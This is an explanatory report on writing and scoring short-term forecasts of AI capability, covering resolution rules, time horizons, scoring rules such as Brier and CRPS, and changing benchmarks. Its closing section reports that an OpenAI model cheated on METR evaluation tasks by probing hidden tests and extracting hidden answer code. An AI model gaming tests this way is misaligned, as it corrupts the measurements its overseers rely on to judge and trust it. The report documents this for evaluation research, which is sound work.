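# Scoring short-term forecasts of AI capability, and linking them to real-world effects

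## What is a short-term AI forecast, and what is needed to check one?

A short-term AI forecast is a prediction about what AI systems will be able to do, or what effects their use will have, about one to eighteen months ahead. Typical subjects are the best score any system will reach on a particular test by December, or the revenue of AI developers. Many of these forecasts have already come due, but nobody can yet check predictions about the more distant future of AI, which attract more attention.

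This report covers forecasts that people make about AI, sometimes with the help of curves they fit to past data. A separate line of research measures how well language models answer forecasting questions about elections or prices.

Much of the evidence comes from organised surveys. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that drew 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, with questions that were due to be settled at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures, policy researchers and "superforecasters". According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency; others came from the public site Good Judgment Open. Those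 contests dealt largely with geopolitics, so the title is evidence of general forecasting skill but not much evidence of knowledge about AI.

### The four parts of a checkable forecast

Public statements about AI are often too vague to check. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) quotes Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, who argues that AI "will eliminate jobs", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who predicts that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear. Neither statement includes a number or a date, so a handful of redundancies would prove Dimon right, and Altman could never be proved wrong, however long we waited. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more specific when he suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, but he said only that this could happen, so no unemployment rate would show his claim to be false.

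To make a prediction checkable, a forecaster has to state the quantity, the date, the rule and source that will settle the answer, and how uncertain they are. Forecasters call settling a question by such a rule *resolution*.

Take an invented benchmark, RepairBench. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators test AI systems and score them. This one consists of 200 faulty programs, and a system's score is the percentage that it mends. On 1 March 2026 someone writes the following question:

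> What will be the highest RepairBench score by the end of 31 December 2026 (UTC)? The answer is the highest qualifying score on the publisher's public leaderboard at that moment. To qualify, a result must use the original 200 tasks, one attempt per task and the publisher's own harness. The best score today is 46%.

The harness is the software, tools and budget that testers give a model during a test. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, so the forecast question has to specify the harness.

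A forecaster answers 70% and is 80% sure the score will land between 58% and 84%. In August a developer announces 81%, but its engineers gave the model five tries at each task and kept the best one. In October the publisher replaces thirty of the tasks and reports 79% on the new set. Neither result qualifies. On 31 December the best qualifying score on the leaderboard is 74%, so the question resolves to that number, four points above her central guess and inside her range. If the question had been just "How well will AI do on RepairBench this year?", people could reasonably have argued for 81%, 79% or 74%.

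Real questions need the same care. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects, Binksmith and colleagues refused to count the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its o3 model, because that score came from the best of five attempts. They reasoned that an engineer at work generally has no access to the hidden tests that would identify the best attempt. For Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity puzzles, they tied the question to the 40 tasks in the original August 2024 release, regardless of any later changes by the publisher. They also gave respondents a starting figure for each benchmark. For Cybench they gave a best score of 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Such an error doesn't change how the question resolves, but it gives respondents the wrong baseline.

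Forecasts about events described in words are harder to check than forecasts about scores. *Hurtling through 2026*, a post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, revisits a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. By the summer, its author had decided that the prediction had failed, but then found the matter more ambiguous than she had assumed. A question can also lose the source needed to answer it. Binksmith and colleagues asked whether OpenAI would rate one of its systems as a "High" risk for persuasion by the end of 2025, but OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April, so the question had no answer.

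### The quantities that forecasters predict

A benchmark score is the simplest quantity to forecast, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The best models then score so close to full marks that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Forecasters therefore also use two measures that can stay useful for longer than a single test.

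**Time horizon.** METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as a length of task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the task length, in the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. To find it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the model on each task several times. Then, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out, a logistic regression relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the fitted curve is

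$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting $p = 0.8$ gives the 80% horizon, $h \times 4^{-1/k}$. If $k$ is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

The curve has only two parameters, so the 80% figure is not a fully separate measurement. METR (2026) notes that a model can get better at the tasks it usually fails and end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the curve.

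A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model works alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. For example, METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a freelance contractor than for someone who knows the code.

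The time-horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Equal multiples of the time horizon also may not be equally difficult to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

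The **Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** gives each model a single number, which Epoch AI estimates from scores on 41 benchmarks. When the same models have been tested on two benchmarks, Epoch can work out which is harder and so place old and new tests on one scale. Doing well on harder tests raises a model's value. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, with no maximum. A value is meaningful only in comparison with others, but a ten-point gain is meant to represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch re-estimates all the values together when new results arrive, so a model's number can shift slightly after its release. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and this weakness carries over to the index.

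Two further measures concern the use of AI. The first, **annualized revenue**, is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, it is well above actual revenue for the year. If monthly revenue rises by $10 million a month, from $100 million in January to $210 million in December, annualized revenue in December is $2.52 billion, while the year's actual revenue is $1.86 billion.

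**Uplift** is how much more a person or team achieves with AI help than without it. An engineer who uses AI to finish a ten-hour job in eight hours has an uplift of 1.25. Researchers also use the word for help with dangerous work, such as the help a chatbot gives a novice trying to make a weapon. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the AI system with people who don't, which is slow and expensive. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, an AI Futures Project forecast of when AI will automate coding, gives uplift more weight than time horizon or revenue, but notes that time horizon is easier to measure.

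### The forms a forecast takes

Some forecasts give the **probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes**. For example, Binksmith and colleagues asked whether OpenAI would report a system at "Medium" or above for model autonomy by the end of 2025. A forecast of 65% is compatible with either outcome, so scorers need many such forecasts to judge a forecaster.

A forecast of a number usually gives a **median with an interval**. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. In January 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40, which means a 60% chance of a value between those two. A survey can combine its respondents' forecasts by taking the median of their medians,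 as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* does. Traders on a prediction market instead spread their probability over ranges. On Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026*, they at one point gave 29% to a score between 170 and 175 and about 6% to a score below 160.

A **fitted trend** describes past data and becomes a forecast when someone extends it to a later date. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI value has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. Extending that line from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 gives about 164 for the best model a year later. The forecaster still has to add a margin of error. Many personal forecasts are trends with an adjustment. The 24-hour median above began with a best measured horizon of about five hours, doubling a little less than twice a year, which gives just under 20 hours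 by December. The forecaster raised that figure in case the recent, faster pace was real.

A **conditional forecast** predicts one event on the assumption that another happens. Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked people to forecast the US economy under each. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and the economists forecast annual growth of 3.5%. If AI progress turns out to be slow, that forecast can't be scored. Checking a conditional forecast therefore requires a rule for deciding whether the condition was met, as well as a rule for resolving the outcome.

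A **scenario** combines many predictions into a story of how events could unfold, with dates. The best known is *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project. A reader has to split a scenario into separate claims before checking it, and some of those claims will depend on others.

### From a test score to an effect in the world

A forecast in any of these forms can be about a test or about something much further from the laboratory. Several steps lie between the two, and forecasters can ask a separate question about each. For an AI system that fixes software, the steps might be as follows, again with invented questions.

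| Step | Question due in December | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | What will be the best RepairBench score? | The publisher's leaderboard |
| Success on real tasks | What share of one firm's fault reports will the system close without help? | The firm's records |
| Productivity | How much faster will the firm's engineers mend faults with the system? | A trial that assigns faults at random to engineers with and without it |
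| Adoption | What share of US software firms will use such a system? | A business survey |
| Economic or social result | How many programmers will US firms employ? | Official employment figures |

Progress can stall between any two rows. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether a task was done well. Even a system that succeeds on real tasks may save little time. According to METR, some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and as systems take on harder work, each failure may take a person longer to fix. To estimate a speedup from a time horizon, researchers would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. Adoption can also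 lag behind capability. Karger and colleagues told their respondents that the three scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could hold back its use.

They also observe that any forecast of AI's economic effects combines a forecast of the systems' abilities with a forecast of their spread through the economy. When they separated the two, most of the experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came from differing views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from differing views of how fast AI would improve. Two people can therefore agree on next year's test scores but expect very different job markets.

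Scoring only the last step of a forecast can miss errors in the earlier steps. Suppose someone predicts that the best RepairBench score will reach 90% and that employment of programmers will fall by 5% as a result. Employment does fall by 5%, but because interest rates rose, and the best score is 74%. The jobs forecast was correct, but the benchmark forecast was wrong, and the result doesn't support the predicted link between them.

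## How is a forecast given a score?

Once a question has resolved, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The crudest rule is the hit rate, which is the share of forecasts that put more than 50% on what happened. It ignores how sure the forecaster was, so correct forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score. It also depends on the choice of questions. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, ran a tournament in the second quarter of 2025 in which 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "No". Anyone who answered "No" every time would have had a hit rate of 80% on those questions.

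### Yes-or-no questions

The **Brier score** is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Unlike a hit rate, the Brier score takes confidence into account. Planned Obsolescence's predictions for 2026 list five things AI systems would be able to do by the end of the year, each with about 80% confidence, and five more they probably still wouldn't be able to do, with four in each list expected to be right. If eight of the ten predictions come true, the hit rate will be 80% regardless of the stated confidence, but the average Brier score will be 0.16 if each prediction was made at 80%, 0.20 if each was made at 60%, and about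 0.20 if each was made at 99%.

The **logarithmic score** is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

$$L = \ln(p_{\text{outcome}})$$

Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. A 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens. If it doesn't, the score is −1.20, because the forecaster gave that outcome a 30% chance.

Forecasters have a reason to exaggerate if their score is just the probability they gave to what happened. Under this rule, a 70% forecast scores 0.7 if the event happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a fair die. Someone who knows that the chance of rolling a six is one in six will average 0.72 by stating 17%, but 0.80 by stating 5%.

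A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 70% chance. The table gives the average score they can expect under each rule, depending on the probability they state.

| Stated probability | Hit rate | Probability given to the outcome | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
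|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.220 | −0.63 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.210 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.250 | −0.76 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.294 | −1.39 |

Under the hit rate, it makes no difference what the person says, provided it is above 50%. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both best at 70%. For the Brier score, a line of algebra shows that this holds for any belief. If the forecaster believes the chance is $q$ and states $p$, the expected score is

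$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when $p$ equals $q$. The expected logarithmic score is also best only when $p = q$.

A small change can stop a rule from being proper. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced a "Brier Index", which is one minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. The institute first claimed that the index was strictly proper, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after a reader pointed out that for a single forecast the index reduces to the plain distance between probability and outcome, the same rule that failed with the die. The index still ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, so the institute's leaderboard didn't change.

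The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on unlikely events. Planned Obsolescence gave a 0.5% chance that humans would lose control of some AI systems beyond recovery during 2026. If that happened, its forecast would get a Brier score of 0.99, and a forecast of 5% would get nearly the same, 0.90. Their logarithmic scores would be −5.3 and −3.0. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores for this reason, since one of its main aims is to forecast rare events with large consequences. But with logarithmic scores, a single confident mistake can ruin a forecaster's record. A forecast of 0% for something that happens scores minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

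### Intervals and whole distributions

For a benchmark score or a revenue figure, forecasters often give an 80% interval, a range they are 80% sure will contain the true value. *Coverage* is the share of such intervals that contain it. If someone gives 50 intervals and 31 contain the true value, coverage is 62%, so the intervals were too narrow.

Coverage on its own is easy to manipulate. On questions about percentages, a forecaster could get about 80% coverage with no useful forecasts by answering "0 to 100" four times out of five and "exactly 3" the fifth time. Coverage also needs many separate outcomes to be informative. Epoch AI reports that in the survey by Binksmith and colleagues, run by the website AI Digest, only 57.7% of 111 valid 80% intervals for AI revenue contained the true figure. All 111 intervals were for the same figure, so one unexpectedly good year for AI companies could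 have caused many reasonable intervals to miss.

The **interval score** charges for width as well as for misses. For an 80% interval from $l$ to $u$, it is

$$S = (u - l) + 10 \times (\text{distance from the outcome to the interval})$$

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval, and lower scores are better. Suppose the outcome is 60. The interval 30 to 55 is 25 wide and misses by 5, so it scores 25 + 50 = 75. The intervals 20 to 80 and 0 to 100 both contain the outcome, so their scores are their widths, 60 and 100. In the RepairBench example above, the forecaster's range of 58 to 84 scored 26 because it contained the outcome of 74.

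The penalty of ten makes the rule proper. Suppose a forecaster raises the top of an interval by one point. This always adds one point for width, and removes ten points of penalty if the outcome lies above the new top. Raising the top is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of such a high outcome is more than 10%. The best top leaves exactly 10% above it, and by the same reasoning the best bottom leaves 10% below it. For other intervals, the penalty is 2 divided by the probability left outside, so a 60% interval, from the 20th to the 80th percentile, has a penalty of five.

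An interval says nothing about which values inside it are more likely. The **continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)** judges the whole distribution:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2 \, dx$$

$F(x)$ is the probability the forecaster gives to a result of $x$ or less, and $y$ is the actual outcome. The term $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question "Will the result be $x$ or less?", and the integral adds up these scores over all values of $x$.

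Suppose another forecaster gives a 25% chance to a RepairBench score of 60, 50% to 70 and 25% to 80. The outcome is 74.

| Range of $x$ | Forecast that the result is $x$ or less | Truth | Squared gap × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 70 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 × 10 = 0.625 |
| 70 to 74 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 × 4 = 2.25 |
| 74 to 80 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 × 6 = 0.375 |

The total is 3.25, and lower is better. If the forecaster had said only "70", the CRPS would have been 4, the distance between 70 and the outcome, so expressing some uncertainty improved the score here.

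The logarithmic score also works for distributions. It is the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the outcome, which measures how concentrated the forecaster's probability was there. But it gives no credit for probability placed near the outcome. If the outcome is 74, someone who put all their probability between 70 and 72 gets minus infinity, and so does someone who put it all between 10 and 12. Their CRPS values would be about 2.7 and 62.7. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score for numerical questions but mixes a small amount of uniform probability into every forecast, so no outcome inside the question's range can produce a score of minus infinity.

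Few people will draw a full distribution for a survey. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) asked for five percentiles (the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th) and calculated the CRPS from those.

### Quantities that grow by multiples

The interval score and the CRPS are in the same units as the quantity being forecast. In a simple average, an error of $10 billion in revenue would far outweigh an error of two percentage points in an opinion poll, and counting revenue in millions instead of billions would make the revenue score a thousand times larger. Lee and colleagues faced this problem with a computer strategy game, where treasuries run into the thousands and cities into the tens. They divided each score by a fixed range for its type of question, which was 2,000 for treasuries and 40 for cities.

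A fixed range puts different questions on a common footing, but time horizons and AI revenue raise another problem because they tend to grow by multiples. Suppose the outcome is 30, and two people had forecast 10 and 50. Both were off by 20. But the outcome was three times the first forecast, while the second forecast was only about 1.7 times the outcome. On a logarithmic scale, the errors are

$$\ln(30/10) = 1.10 \qquad \ln(50/30) = 0.51$$

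These errors are easier to picture as lengths of time. If the quantity doubles every four months, it was at 10 about six months before the question resolved and would reach 50 about three months after.

The choice of scale can change which forecast scores better. With the same outcome of 30, two 80% intervals, 5 to 20 and 40 to 160, each span a factor of four and miss by 10. In plain units, the lower interval gets a penalty of 115 and the higher one 220, mostly because the higher one is so wide. In logarithms, the penalties are 5.4 for the lower interval and 4.3 for the higher one, so the higher one scores better.

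Taking logarithms of the quantity before applying the interval score doesn't change what an honest forecaster should say, because the 90th percentile is still the 90th percentile on a log scale. The Brier Index lost its guarantee because it transformed the score rather than the quantity.

Some forecasters already seem to think in multiples. Planned Obsolescence gives a median time-horizon forecast of 24 hours, with a lower figure of 15 and an upper figure of about 40. The upper figure is much further from the median in hours, but both are a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7 away. For the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, it gives a median of $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. Even in multiples, that range extends further above the median than below it, by a factor of about 2.7 compared with 1.8.

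Plain points make more sense than logarithms for some AI questions. A benchmark score can't keep doubling because it can't go above 100%, and Epoch AI intends equal gains on its Capabilities Index to mean equal progress. Whoever runs the survey should choose the scale before the answers are known, since anyone choosing afterwards could pick the one that favours a particular forecaster.

### Scores relative to a crowd, a rival or a trend

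A Brier score of 0.16 or a CRPS of 3.25 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Metaculus publishes two comparisons, both based on the logarithmic score. Its *baseline score* compares a forecast with one that gives every outcome the same probability. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the answer is yes and −132 if it is no.

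Its *peer score* compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It is the average gap between that person's logarithmic score and each of the others', times 100:

$$\text{Peer}_i = \frac{100}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} (L_i - L_j)$$

Suppose Ana says 80%, Ben 60% and Chloe 30%, and the event happens. Their logarithmic scores are −0.223, −0.511 and −1.204. Ana beats Ben by 0.288 and Chloe by 0.981. Her peer score is the average of those two differences multiplied by 100, which is 63.4. Ben's is 20.3 and Chloe's is −83.7. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero.

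A crowd's median forecast usually scores better than most of its members. On Metaculus, it averages a peer score of about 12.9, enough to rank in the top ten over every two-year period since 2016. But a peer score is relative to other forecasters, so the same forecasts would earn fewer points against stronger ones.

Metaculus compares two forecasters by taking the difference between their logarithmic scores. Ana's lead over Ben would be 28.8. A scorer can also compare a forecast with a naive trend. If a straight line through earlier RepairBench results had pointed to 66 for December, it would have been 8 points below the outcome of 74. The central guess of 70 was 4 points below, so the forecaster's judgement would have halved the error. If a forecaster can't beat the trend line over many questions, their expertise isn't adding much.

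Subtracting other people's scores from a forecaster's own doesn't change which forecast is best to give, because nobody's forecast affects the others' scores. But someone who only cares about ranking first may do better by exaggerating their forecasts and hoping for luck, especially if there are few questions. Metaculus says only that its tournament scoring is "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions.

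Metaculus also takes timing into account. It averages a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open, with zero for any time before their first forecast. The question "Will the best RepairBench score pass 80% by December?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If the average covered only the days before resolution, forecasters could gain by starting close to 100% and lowering their forecasts later. After an early "yes", only their high forecasts would count, while after a "no" in December, those would be averaged with months of low ones. Metaculus prevents this by scoring the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero, so that every day has a fixed weight.

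The AI Digest survey took one forecast from each person but had its own problem with timing, because it was open when OpenAI announced o3. The model's reported score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 24%, against a previous best of 2%. Only later respondents could take this into account. When AI Futures Project reported how its staff had done on the survey's leaderboard, it gave separate ranks for the two groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, came 41st of 413 overall but eighth of the 138 people who answered before the announcement.

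Neither AI Futures Project nor Epoch AI gives the leaderboard's formula in its account of the results. Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and was in charge of resolving the questions, so he kept his own entry anonymous. According to Epoch AI, scores run from about −6 to 2. On the benchmark questions, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. These figures suggest that a typical score is close to zero and that people could lose many more points than they could gain. Without the formula, nobody can convert a leaderboard score into a Brier or peer score, or tell whether revenue was scored on a logarithmic scale.

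### Questions of unequal difficulty

Some questions are harder than others, even for a perfect forecaster. In the algebra above, the term $q(1-q)$ remains even when someone states the right probability. It is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, but less than 0.05 for one with a 95% chance. A mediocre forecaster who answers only easy questions can therefore get a better Brier score than an excellent forecaster who answers hard ones.

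A forecaster can also get a decent score by knowing how often questions of a certain type resolve "Yes". In the Metaculus tournament, someone who said 20% on every yes-or-no question would have averaged 0.16, against 0.25 for saying 50%. Their forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated, since 20% of the events happened, but would have given no indication of which events those would be. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* explains that the Brier score can be split into calibration and discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

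If all forecasters answer the same questions, a peer score largely adjusts for difficulty, because a hard question worsens everyone's raw score. If they answer different questions, the scorer has to estimate how hard each one was. *An IRT forecasting model* uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and forecasters' skill together.

A simpler method compares forecasts with a prediction market. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for comparing AI systems with human forecasters, takes some of its questions from such markets. *The copier line* found in the benchmark's code that the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the market put one event at 90% and another at 40%, and both happened. The difficulties are 0.01 and 0.36. A forecaster who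 said 80% on the first has a Brier score of 0.04, which is 0.03 worse than the market. A forecast of 50% on the second scores 0.25, which is 0.11 better than the market. The first forecast has the better raw score, but the second was better forecasting. Someone who copied the market price would get an adjusted score of zero.

These adjustments become less trustworthy when the groups have few questions in common. On ForecastBench, superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024 and newer AI systems answered others. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the comparison is an extrapolation, not a head-to-head contest. Good Judgment is a forecasting firm with an interest in how superforecasters compare, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also warns that the extrapolation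 grows less reliable over time. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

### Conditional forecasts

Consider the forecast "If the best RepairBench score passes 80% by June, there is an 80% chance that a large software firm will announce job cuts by December." If the score passes 80% by June, a scorer can apply the Brier score as usual. If it doesn't, the scorer should cancel the question.

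Cancelling is what keeps the rule proper. Say the forecaster gives the condition a 25% chance, and thinks job cuts are 80% likely if it is met. When a failed condition cancels the question, the expected Brier penalty is

$$0.25 \times \big[(p - 0.8)^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2\big]$$

This is lowest when $p$ is 0.8, which is what the forecaster believes. If a failed condition counted as "no", the best answer would be 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. That is the chance that the condition and the outcome both happen, rather than the chance of the outcome if the condition is met.

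The drawback is that many conditional forecasts are never scored, because their conditions aren't met. Someone who makes ten, each with a 25% chance that its condition is met, should expect only two or three to be scored. A foolish forecast about an unlikely condition will therefore usually not hurt the forecaster's score.

Even a good score doesn't show that the condition caused the outcome. Good AI systems and job cuts might both be more likely in a year when software firms are short of money and looking hard for savings. Lee and colleagues separate forecasts of what happens when a condition arises naturally from forecasts of what happens when somebody brings it about. To score the second kind, they use saved copies of the strategy game. They change one thing in a copy, such as a civilization's form of government or the gold in its treasury, then play the altered game forward and score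 the forecasts against the result. The original game shows what would have happened without the change.

Even if AI progress is rapid and growth in the real economy matches what the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast for that case, scorers won't be able to replay the same years with slow progress to see how much of the growth was due to AI.

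## Do AI tests stay the same long enough to settle a forecast?

Every scoring rule compares a forecast with an outcome. When the question is about an AI test, that outcome can change after people have made their forecasts. Publishers rewrite tasks, testers run only part of a test or use different software, and models sometimes become too capable for a test to measure before the question closes. A forecaster's score may then not reflect how well they judged AI progress.

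### When the tasks change

OSWorld is a set of 361 simple computer-use tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. In their survey, Binksmith and colleagues asked what the best score on it would be at the end of 2025. Unlike most benchmarks, OSWorld changes continuously. Epoch AI reports that an update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks and that 10% of the instructions changed again afterwards. Another 10% of the tasks rely on live data from the web, so they can change without anyone editing the benchmark. The survey's starting figure of 24.5% and its final figure therefore come from largely different tests.

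Epoch AI also changed the final figure from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its account of the results. For a forecaster whose 80% interval ran from 50% to 70%, the revision put the result outside the interval and raised the interval score from 20 to 46.

Correcting a test causes similar problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update to the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of all its problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, went from 50 problems to 43. Suppose a system had solved 30 of the original 50, and all 30 stayed in the set unchanged. Its score would rise from 60% to about 70% without it solving anything new. The corrected set measures mathematical ability better, but people who made forecasts in January had the old one in mind. If a question says only "the best FrontierMath score", forecasters can reasonably disagree about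 which set should settle it.

### Different testers, missing tasks and faulty ones

FrontierMath's starting and final scores also came from different testers. After OpenAI announced o3, the survey gave respondents a starting score of 24%, from OpenAI's internal tests. The final score of 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was about 18.7%. Progress over the year was therefore about 17 points measured from OpenAI's starting score, or about 22 points using only Epoch's results. Someone who correctly predicted a 22-point rise and added it to the 24% starting score would have answered 46%, about five points too high.

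The survey question on RE-Bench was resolved with a score that left out some of the benchmark's problems. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, and its score is an average on a scale where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts. The question resolved at 1.13, the average for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five problems. If the model had scored 0.5 on each of the other two, its average would have been 0.95, slightly below the human experts, while scores of 1.5 on each would have raised it to 1.24.

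The missing problems also affect the highest possible score. Epoch AI's estimated maximums for the seven problems range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82. With five problems, the maximum average could be from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two the testers left out. Epoch also thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which weren't tested, might have done better than Gemini 3 Pro.

A test can stay the same and still be faulty. Human annotators had checked the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, but analyses cited in Epoch AI's review of the survey put the remaining error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI then audited 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found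 that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

The bad tests lower scores, and the remembered answers raise them. The survey question still had a clear answer, 80.9%, but that figure is a weaker measure of how well models fix software than respondents would have assumed. Epoch had doubted that flawed problems kept scores near 80%, partly because different models had together solved 87% of the set. OpenAI's audit makes flawed problems a more plausible explanation, though a test that rejects one correct solution may accept another.

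### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same day in September. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which doesn't depend on who made the model, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model keeps in view as it works.

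Suppose a forecaster had given a 20% chance that any system would pass 90% by the end of 2026. The Brier score would be 0.04 if only the standard harness counted and no later model passed 90%, but 0.64 if either harness counted. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which makes sense for comparing GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models. A forecaster interested in what the model can do with its developer's best software might reasonably prefer the score from the other harness.

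### When models outgrow the tasks

METR can measure a time horizon only if it has tasks long enough for the best models to fail. Its original tasks mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, and by February METR (2026) was describing that set as nearly saturated. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, and in May it added the warning about values above 16 hours.

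In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. On one task, the model submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

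| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

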